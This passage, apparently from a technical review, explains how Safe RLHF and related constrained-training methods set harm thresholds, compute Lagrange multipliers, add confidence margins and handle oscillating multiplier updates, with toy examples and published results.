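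These percentages also depend on the safe response's cost. If that cost were −10, a threshold of 0 would allow 66.7% of responses to be harmful. A team that retrains its cost model could therefore accidentally loosen its limit without changing the threshold.

Suppose the team wants exactly 5% harm on B. The threshold it needs depends on the cost scale:

| Cost | Safe response scores −2 | Safe response scores −10 |
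|---|---|---|
| Signed cost | −1.65 | −9.25 |
| Rectified cost (severity) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm indicator or probability | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A non-negative severity score removes the dependence on refusals, but its threshold limits frequency multiplied by severity. A threshold of 0.25 allows 25% of responses to cost 1, or 5% to cost 5, or 0.5% to cost 50. This works if the operator has decided that one response with a cost of 50 is as bad as fifty with a cost of 1. The Safe RLHF cost model doesn't provide such a scale, because its costs reflect how likely annotators are to label a response unsafe or rank it as the more harmful of two. An insult that nearly everyone labels unsafe can therefore get a high cost however little damage it does.

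Harm probability is the cost scale that an operator can translate directly into a number of harmful answers. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, a budget of 0.05 allows 5,000 harmful answers a day and a budget of 0.001 allows 100. People can debate those numbers without knowing anything about the cost model. *Safety as a Budget* tests harm budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, which correspond to true rates of harmful answers only if the scorer is right on average.

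A team that already has a signed cost model can convert its scores to probabilities. The classification term that Dai and colleagues use is a logistic regression on the safety labels, so $\sigma(c)$ estimates the probability that an annotator would label the response unsafe. A cost of +5 becomes 99.3%, −2 becomes 11.9%, and −10 becomes less than 0.005%. The average of these probabilities estimates the harm rate. Averaging the raw costs averages log-odds, so a response scored as very clearly safe can cancel out one scored as clearly unsafe. The harm rankings in the same loss also influence the scores, so the team should check the converted probabilities against new labels before relying on them.

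The rankings are still useful because safety labels alone don't show which of two unsafe responses is worse. Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with a safety classifier's raw output as its cost, and this improved harmlessness much less efficiently than their cost model did. However, the classifier's raw output was also on a log-odds scale, so the comparison is not evidence against training on probabilities.

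### The multiplier as the price of a stricter threshold

Once the scale is settled, the multiplier measures how much a stricter threshold would cost. Let $V(\tau)$ be the best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty under threshold $\tau$. Under strong duality, it equals the lowest value of the dual function:

$$V(\tau) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\big[G(\lambda) + \lambda\tau\big], \qquad G(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]\big\}$$

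The threshold appears only in the term $\lambda\tau$. A small change in $\tau$ also changes the best $\lambda$, but the expression in brackets is flat at its minimum, so that shift has no first-order effect. What remains is

$$\frac{dV}{d\tau} = \lambda^\star$$

Lowering the threshold by a small amount $\epsilon$ therefore costs about $\lambda^\star\epsilon$ of the objective. Economists call such a rate a *shadow price*. On prompt B the prices are:

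| Threshold | Harmful share | Multiplier | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| −1 | 14.3% | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| −1.5 | 7.1% | 0.65 | −0.29 |
| −1.9 | 1.4% | 0.89 | −0.59 |
| −2 | 0% | no finite value | −0.69 |

Tightening the threshold from 0 to −1 lowers the objective by 0.474, of which 0.286 is lost reward and 0.188 is a larger KL penalty. As expected, the total lies between the marginal losses per unit of threshold at 0 and −1. The marginal loss grows without limit as the threshold approaches −2, but tightening from −1.9 to −2 lowers the objective by only about 0.10 in total.

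The multiplier $\lambda$ is the reward given up per unit of cost, which is hard to judge because the unit means little to an operator. The reward given up per harmful response prevented is more useful. On B, tightening the threshold by one unit reduces the number of harmful responses by a seventh of all responses, so preventing one harmful response takes $7\lambda$ of reward. This is 2.9 reward points at a threshold of 0 and 6.2 at −1.9. With an indicator cost, $\lambda$ is already the reward given up per harmful response prevented.

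Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.9 helpfulness points between two responses means that people pick the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time, and a gap of 6.2 means they do so 99.8% of the time. The developer can keep tightening the threshold as long as they judge that preventing one more harmful answer is worth losing that much helpfulness.

A high multiplier doesn't always justify loosening the limit. On B, it only reflects how highly the reward model scores the harmful answer. But the same multiplier could also result from the model refusing harmless questions, a loss the operator would care about. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to read the responses whose probability fell.

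A developer can estimate prices before any training. In their work on aligning a model at inference time, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and scored them all for reward and cost. Reweighting these samples gives an estimate of the expected cost at any multiplier, and a binary search finds the multiplier that meets a given threshold. The system then answers each prompt by drawing 20 responses and returning the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. They repeated this for a range of thresholds:

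| Threshold | Multiplier | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | infeasible | |

The useful range of thresholds is about one point wide. A threshold of −3 has no effect, because choosing by reward alone already gives a mean cost of −3.5. Between −4.25 and −4.5, the reward given up rises tenfold, so a developer would need a strong reason to go that far. A threshold of −5 is infeasible for this method because it can only choose among responses that the starting model already gives. Training could move the policy further.

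These trade-offs are measured in the units of two learned models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation. Their explanation is plausible, but the stricter setting may also have improved harmlessness too little for another judge to detect.

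### How researchers have picked thresholds

Researchers have often chosen a threshold based on the starting model. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama because its average cost was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B because its average was higher. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* required its own method to improve on the reference policy by 10 points. The reference policy's mean cost was about 0, so the paper set a threshold of −10 for its Safe RLHF baseline. Dai and colleagues used 0, −3 and −3 in their three rounds of training.

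The cost models in the first two papers were trained only on comparisons, without safety labels to set the zero point. A threshold of −4 may therefore not represent the same level of harm under two different models. The distance between the threshold and the starting model's average cost is more meaningful, but it measures improvement, not how much harm remains. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, with the threshold at −10, the cost model still classified 7% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as unsafe, down from 45% before training.

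Thresholds also transfer badly between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one cost threshold of 20 to six simulated robot tasks. On two of them, every method's reward fell to near zero, so good methods could not be distinguished from bad ones. The paper otherwise scales its thresholds to each task's difficulty. A language-model team faces a similar problem when it reuses a threshold on a new mix of prompts.

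An older approach sets the threshold at the point where a score stops tracking the quality it is meant to measure. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two automatic rewards. One measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity as a substitute for human ratings.

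When they maximized either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the *proxy point* and use it as the threshold. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate peaks, and that pair made better thresholds.

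Their best-performing method kept the policy as close as possible to the pretrained model while holding each reward at its proxy point. With thresholds 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. Thresholds 10% higher pushed the rewards past their useful range and also gave worse results.

Finding the proxy points took ten preliminary runs. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, twice as long as usual, with a search method that needs only the evaluation scores. This performed well and took much less computation. They caution that the range of workable threshold pairs was small, so the initial guesses had a moderate chance of including a reasonable one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the proxy-point method with a reward model based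 on a language model.

The same idea can be used to find how strict a cost threshold on harm is worth setting. Suppose that once the mean cost falls below −6, human raters find no further drop in harmful responses. A threshold of −9 would then lower the mean cost without making anyone safer. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some access to the true evaluation. The operator must still decide how much harm is acceptable.

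### Leaving a margin for sampling error

After training, a team can only estimate whether the policy meets the threshold. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the team scores 1,000 independent responses. The standard error of the mean is $10/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$, and the one-sided 95% margin is

$$1.645 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.52$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the true mean is at or below 0, the team needs a measured mean of −0.52 or lower. Four times as many samples would halve the margin. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts would not count as 1,000 independent samples, because responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs.

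With a harm-rate budget of 5%, a model passes an exact binomial test at the same confidence level only if 38 or fewer of 1,000 responses are harmful. A team that aims for exactly 5% in training should therefore expect to fail the test most of the time.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a margin into training. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some prompts for a final test. It uses the rest to train a policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

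$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K(\delta)\,\hat{S}[c] \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{S}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, $B$ is the batch size and $n$ is the number of reserved prompts. The number $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $t$ is the matching quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 for large samples when $\delta = 0.1$. The factors 4 and 2 worked well in the paper's experiments. They inflate the margin because training repeatedly checks the policy against the same data, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

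The trained policy then answers the reserved prompts, and HC-RLHF computes an upper confidence bound on its mean cost:

$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs in the test. If $U$ is at or below the threshold, HC-RLHF returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the team can go back to its base model. The algorithm as printed compares the bound with zero, so anyone using another threshold has to subtract it from the costs first.

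The theorem states that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose true mean cost exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\delta$. This can happen only if the upper bound is below the true mean, which has probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds however the policy was trained, because training never used the reserved prompts. It assumes that the average of the test costs is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if costs have known limits, but its margin is wider. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin is 1.55 instead of 0.52 in the example with 1,000 samples.

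Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that $\delta$ allows. But all 30 policies passed the final test, so the safe results came from the pessimistic training constraint, and the experiment gives no evidence that the test would reject an unsafe policy.

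They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 reserved for the test. Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They note that one run per threshold cannot establish a failure rate.

The size of the training margin also complicates this comparison. With a batch of 128 and a cost standard deviation of 10, the margin would be about 5 points, compared with 0.2 for the final test, so HC-RLHF would be training toward a mean cost about 5 points below its stated threshold. A fairer comparison would lower Safe RLHF's threshold by the same amount.

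Passing the test supports a claim about the mean cost that the learned cost model assigns on prompts from the same distribution as the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee assumes a fixed prompt distribution and can weaken when users rephrase requests to avoid detection or when rare harmful prompts become common. They trained their cost model only on comparisons, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, which shares two authors with the HC-RLHF paper, later argues that limits on expected cost give no guarantee about the worst outcomes.

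The same procedure would work with an indicator cost. Passing the test at $\delta = 0.1$ could then give an operator a usable statement, such as "we are 90% confident that this scorer would judge fewer than 5% of responses to such prompts harmful". For that confidence level to hold, the team would have to test only one policy, and only once. If it tested five policies that were all slightly over the limit, each on fresh prompts, there could be up to a 41% chance that at least one would pass. Even with a single test, a sample of 4,000 responses has a 67% chance of containing no example of a harm that occurs in one of every 10,000 responses.

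## Running the policy and multiplier updates

Once a team has chosen a threshold, training has to find a multiplier that keeps the policy within it. Safe RLHF makes small updates to both the policy and the multiplier at every step. Later methods calculate the multiplier before training, adjust it only after a full training run, or replace it with a fixed penalty.

### One Safe RLHF iteration

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes two responses to each. The reward model and the cost model score every finished response. Dai and colleagues also charge every token for moving away from the reference policy, and they split this KL penalty evenly between the two scores:

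$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k_t, \qquad k_t = \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid \cdot)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the reward model's score $r_t$ and the cost model's score $c_t$ are zero except at the last token. Deviating from the reference policy lowers the reward and raises the cost.

The algorithm next estimates two advantages for each token, $A^r_t$ from the rewards and $A^c_t$ from the costs. Leaving out PPO's clipping, it updates the policy to reduce the loss

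$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t\,(A^r_t - \lambda A^c_t)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each gets half the weight, and at $\lambda = 19$ the cost gets 95%. Without the division, a large multiplier would also mean very large policy updates.

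The published formula clips the reward and cost terms separately and takes the minimum for each. This limits how far an update can go when raising the reward, but not when lowering the cost. Combining the two advantages before clipping avoids this problem.

The full loss has one more term, which continues ordinary supervised training on the Alpaca instruction data so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

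$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

The multiplier's learning rate is $\alpha$, and $J_C$ is the mean cost minus the threshold. Dai and colleagues estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs, which reduces noise but adds delay. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the mean of 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.9. Averaging eight such batches reduces that to about 0.3, but the average then takes eight steps to fully reflect a change in the policy.

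They ran the whole procedure three times, each time starting from the previous round's model. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 throughout, and these settings changed:

| Round | Threshold | Initial $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | Weight on supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |

### How fast the multiplier recovers

Updating $\ln\lambda$ keeps the multiplier positive without any extra rule. The drawback is that a small multiplier moves very slowly. Suppose $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.05 while the policy was safe, and the mean cost then rises to 5 above the threshold. Treating the steps as continuous, $\lambda$ grows at the rate $\alpha\lambda^2 J_C$, so the number of steps it needs to get back to 1 is

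$$\frac{1/0.05 - 1/1}{\alpha J_C} = \frac{19}{0.04 \times 5} = 95$$

An additive update, $\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha J_C$, would add 0.2 per step and take about 5 steps. The logarithmic update would need 380 steps with the first round's $\alpha$ of 0.01.

Most of the recovery happens at the end. Halfway through the 95 steps, $\lambda$ is still below 0.1, so the cost has less than 10% of the weight in the policy update even though the policy is far over its limit. If training stopped then, the policy would have learned mostly from the reward.

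When the multiplier $\lambda$ is above 1, the same factor makes it change faster. If the violation stayed at 5, seven updates would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to about 1,750. A single update with the mean cost only slightly under the threshold could then reduce $\lambda$ almost to zero. The learning rate therefore has to suit both the size of the costs and the range of multipliers the team expects.

### Why a larger multiplier has a bounded effect

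Splitting the KL penalty also changes what the multiplier can do. Adding up the two scores with their weights gives the objective for a fixed $\lambda$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c]}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Ignoring the supervised term, the best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,(r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y))}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta}\right)$$

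Under the ordinary Lagrangian, the exponent is $(r - \lambda c)/\beta$, so a large enough multiplier can make a harmful response arbitrarily rare. Here the exponent approaches $-2c/\beta$ as $\lambda$ grows, which limits how rare the response can become.

At $\beta = 0.1$ this limit hardly matters. If one response's cost is 1 higher than another's, training can still reduce its probability relative to the other by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and will probably stop long before that. The limit could only matter for responses whose costs are almost equal, since a gap of 0.1 allows a factor of about 7. At $\beta = 1$, even a gap of 1 would allow only a factor of about 7.

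The split also affects how to read a training log. Safe RLHF at multiplier $\lambda$ has the same best policy as the ordinary Lagrangian with a KL coefficient of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. On prompt B, with $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of 0, the Safe RLHF multiplier settles at 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary Lagrangian. A multiplier that works in Safe RLHF may therefore be wrong for another method, even with the same reward and cost models.

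### What the 2023 experiments found

In 2023, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with three rounds of Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful before this training and 2.45% after. Its Elo ratings, computed from wins and losses in human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness means the model had not simply learned to refuse.

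Other parts of the procedure changed along with the multiplier. In every round, the team collected new responses and retrained the reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model with adversarial prompts (red-teaming) and added the successful kinds to the training set. They lowered the threshold from 0 to −3 after the first round. The design cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of adapting $\lambda$. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, which probably resembled the ones used in training. The result is good evidence for the whole procedure on prompts of that kind.

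The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop coincided with the start of red-teaming, which probably produced harder cases. Because the cost model misclassified about 15% of test responses in the last two rounds, human labels were needed to establish the final harm rate of 2.45%.

One comparison isolates the effect of scoring harm separately from helpfulness. The team also collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses and trained with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Both results support scoring harm separately, whatever method then sets the weight.

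### Fixed weights and an adapted multiplier

To test the adapted multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models on $r - \nu c$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 and above favored harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. The models with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than Safe RLHF.

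In theory, a fixed weight $\nu$ has the same best policy as the adapted multiplier if $\nu$ equals the optimal multiplier and the KL coefficient is the same. Any advantage of the adapted multiplier must therefore come from finding a better weight than the seven on the list, or from the way the weight changes during training. A direct test would fix $\nu$ at the value where the adapted multiplier settled and repeat both runs several times.

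The KL penalty also complicates the comparison. A cost gap of 1 changes the fixed-weight reward by 100 points when $\nu$ is 100, but changes the Safe RLHF reward by at most 1. The most extreme fixed-weight runs may have done badly partly because the KL penalty was too weak to restrain them.

The practical case for adapting $\lambda$ is stronger. A team with a target threshold can aim for it in one run, whereas it would have to find a suitable fixed weight by trial and error. But if the team can calculate the multiplier in advance, a single run with the weight fixed at that value is enough.

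### Solving for the multiplier first

The dual function depends on $\lambda$ alone, and Huang and colleagues point out that a team can estimate it entirely from the reference policy's responses. For each prompt, sample $K$ responses, score them once, and give each a weight:

$$w_i(\lambda) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i - \lambda c_i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \widehat{\mathbb{E}}[c \mid x] = \frac{\sum_i w_i(\lambda)\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i(\lambda)}$$

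The second formula estimates the mean cost of the best policy at that $\lambda$ without training it. Averaging over prompts and adjusting $\lambda$ until the mean meets the threshold takes very little computation. The same scored responses also work for other thresholds and values of $\beta$.

Huang and colleagues then train the model once, with $\lambda$ fixed, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a supervised method that trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward, the ideal DPO policy is the same as the ideal RLHF policy for that reward. Huang and colleagues draw artificial preferences according to the net reward $r - \lambda c$.

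They tested this on Alpaca-7B with 1,000 prompts, 128 responses per prompt and the first-round Safe RLHF cost model. For each of eight target improvements in safety, they calculated the multiplier, trained a model and measured its mean safety score. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their constraints. A second version replaces the separate reward and cost models with two policies, one trained on helpfulness preferences and the other on safety preferences. It uses their log-probability ratios to the reference policy as scores.

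The sample limits the estimate's accuracy. Reweighting 128 responses can't represent a policy whose KL divergence from the reference on that prompt exceeds $\ln 128$, or about 4.9. With a small $\beta$, nearly all the weight may fall on a single response, and the formula then predicts the cost of the best of 128 responses instead of that of a fully trained policy. If safe responses are so rare that none appears in the sample, the method will underestimate what training could achieve.

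Chittepu and colleagues use the same calculation in their inference-time method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which chooses among sampled responses without training the model. LARA also works with methods that steer each token during generation, but the multiplier is then only a reasonable guess, because the correct next-token probability depends on every possible continuation, which is too much to compute.

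Selecting from complete responses worked best among the inference-time methods compared and came close to models fine-tuned with preference data, but it requires generating several responses for every query. Both LARA and the one-shot method depend on the calibration prompts, so a multiplier calculated for one mix of prompts can miss the threshold on another.

### Training fully at each multiplier

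A multiplier calculated from ideal policies may be slightly wrong for a real network. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that solving the dual only once does not give the best policy in the network's parameter space, and that ordinary primal-dual training often fails to converge. They instead train the policy nearly to completion at the current $\lambda$, update $\lambda$ from the trained policy, and repeat.

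On prompt B, with $\beta = 1$, a threshold of 0 and an additive update with $\alpha = 0.04$, the multiplier starts at 0 and moves to 0.17, 0.28, 0.34, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, approaching 0.42. On a language model, each of those updates would need its own training run. A larger $\alpha$ would reduce the number of updates, but only up to a point. Chittepu and colleagues show that each unit increase in $\lambda$ lowers the expected cost by the average variance of costs within a prompt, divided by $\beta$. This rate is 10 near the solution on prompt B, so with any $\alpha$ above 0.2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error.

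Zhang and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can find an optimal constrained policy, up to a gap that reflects the limits of what the network can represent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* argues, however, that repeatedly training to near-optimality takes a lot of computation, and that each run still solves its problem only approximately.

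DPO reduces the compute needed for the repeated runs. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces constrained DPO, in which the reward and cost models score a fixed set of response pairs once. At each new $\lambda$, the algorithm marks the response with the higher $r - \lambda c$ in each pair as preferred and trains on the relabeled pairs. It then samples four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, measures their mean cost and updates $\lambda$. Finally, it returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

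Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a limit of 0, the multiplier settled near 0.4. The team compared the result with several other models on 2,000 test prompts:

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

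The comparison with Safe RLHF is weak because the Safe RLHF model started from the older Alpaca-7B. It also ended far below the limit, so it gave up more reward than the constraint required. The two constrained DPO models are easier to compare. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.4 raised the mean cost by almost 9 points. In the earlier test of fixed weights, Dai and colleagues tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.5, so they could easily have missed the best value.

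The model at $\lambda = 0.4$ also clearly shows that an average limit can permit harmful responses. Its costs had a standard deviation of 16.70. If they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half its responses would have had positive costs. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, it listed steps, while the model at $\lambda = 1$ described legal import procedures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.4 model gives more harmful responses, but select it because it has the higher reward and meets the limit.

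The algorithm always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the size of the lead no longer matters. On prompt B, the harmful response is preferred when $\lambda$ is below 2/7 and the safe one when it is above, so the smooth trade-off on a single prompt disappears. The printed update also lets $\lambda$ go below zero, as Huang and colleagues note. This could happen if the policy stayed well within the limit, and the multiplier would then reward harm. Setting negative values to zero fixes this.

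### A fixed penalty on the average cost

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the multiplier update and instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

with $\lambda$ fixed. During training, the penalty applies only when the mean cost of the current batch is above the threshold. The method, CS-RLHF, also has a new cost model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is harmful.

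The argument for a fixed penalty comes from the theory of exact penalties. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy within the limit, which incurs no penalty, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. If $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, any policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ incurs a penalty of more than $\lambda\epsilon$, which is greater than any reward it could receive. The best policy under the fixed penalty therefore exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, and its reward is at least as high as that of $\pi^\star$. This proof assumes that $\pi^\star$ has a non-negative reward. If rewards range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the same argument needs $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

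The bound is loose at the team's weight of 20. If rewards go up to 10, it allows the mean cost to exceed the limit by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A better argument uses the shadow price $\lambda^\star$. Exceeding the limit by a small amount $v$ can raise the best achievable value by at most $\lambda^\star v$, and it incurs a penalty of $\lambda v$. So for any fixed weight $\lambda$ above $\lambda^\star$, the penalty is larger than the gain, and the best policy meets the limit exactly.

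The fixed penalty also leads to the same policy as the Lagrangian. On prompt B, with a signed cost and a threshold of 0, every fixed weight above 0.42 gives a policy that answers harmfully 28.6% of the time. The fixed penalty may be easier to train with, but it doesn't make an average limit stricter.

To separate the new cost model from the new objective, the team trained all four combinations. Human evaluators then judged the responses to a set of its own prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training:

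| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The full method also gave the most responses that were both safe and helpful, 85.5% on JailbreakBench compared with 47.0% for Safe RLHF. An outside classifier, WildGuard, ranked the four models in the same order for safety. Switching to the fixed penalty while keeping Safe RLHF's cost model gained 10.5 points on JailbreakBench. That is a little over two standard errors for 200 prompts, without accounting for variation between training runs.

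The last combination's large advantage over the others is harder to explain. Safe RLHF's multiplier settings suit costs that range over tens of points. On a scale from 0 to 1, a violation of 0.1 moves the multiplier one-fiftieth as fast as a violation of 5. Unless the team retuned those settings, the Lagrangian run with the new cost model would have had a much weaker penalty than the fixed weight of 20.

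The published thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5, although a probability can't be negative. If they are used as written, the penalty never switches off, and the method amounts to training on $r - 20c$. If the signs are reversed, as in Safe RLHF's notation, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5. A policy that gives harmful answers 6% of the time would be well below both limits, so the constraint would not explain why the harm rate fell that low.

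A separate test of the penalty weight has a similar problem. The team compared a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. The varying multiplier left many jailbreak responses unsafe. The fixed weight made all of them safe by the cost model's standard, but it also made many responses less helpful. Since the fixed weight was at least three times as large, the test mostly shows the effect of a stronger penalty.

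The case against Safe RLHF's cost model is also mixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that rankings can overwhelm safety labels, because $K$ responses yield $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. In its example, a response labeled safe gets a positive cost because annotators rank it as more harmful than an even safer one. But Safe RLHF's loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With that loss, the response in the example would get a cost of −0.45, which is below zero and therefore safe.

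The team's test results are more worrying. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, its cost model misclassified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 58%, far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported. The difference is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably used different model versions, cutoffs or data.

CS-RLHF deliberately limits the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that limiting the cost of every sample would mean controlling the worst response in the whole response space, which would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". This is a fair objection to training against the single worst response, but not to averaging the rectified cost, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c - \tau, 0)]$, which penalizes every sample whose cost exceeds $\tau$ without searching for the worst one.

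The team uses this kind of penalty after training, generating ten responses to each prompt and picking the one with the highest $r - \lambda\max(c - \tau, 0)$. A human expert judged 76 of 80 responses chosen this way to be safe, and 73 to be both safe and helpful. For the Safe RLHF model's responses, the figures were 49 and 44.

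## Oscillating multipliers and which checkpoint to keep

When training updates the policy and the multiplier together, both can oscillate. Harm rises, the multiplier rises after a delay, the policy overcorrects by refusing too often, the multiplier falls, and the harm returns. The final model's harmfulness then depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

### One cycle, step by step

The toy case with one prompt shows how this happens. Its harmful full answer has reward 2 and cost +1, and its refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. At a threshold of 0, the best policy gives each half the time, as the reference policy does, and the correct multiplier is 1. Let $u$ be the log-odds of a full answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.5, each step updates the policy and then uses the new policy's mean cost to update the multiplier:

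$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.5\,(2 - 2\lambda_t - 0.1\,u_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[c]\big)$$

Starting from the reference policy with no penalty, the run goes as follows:

| Step | Multiplier | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 89% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 13 | 0.26 | 39% |
| 17 | 1.17 | 81% |

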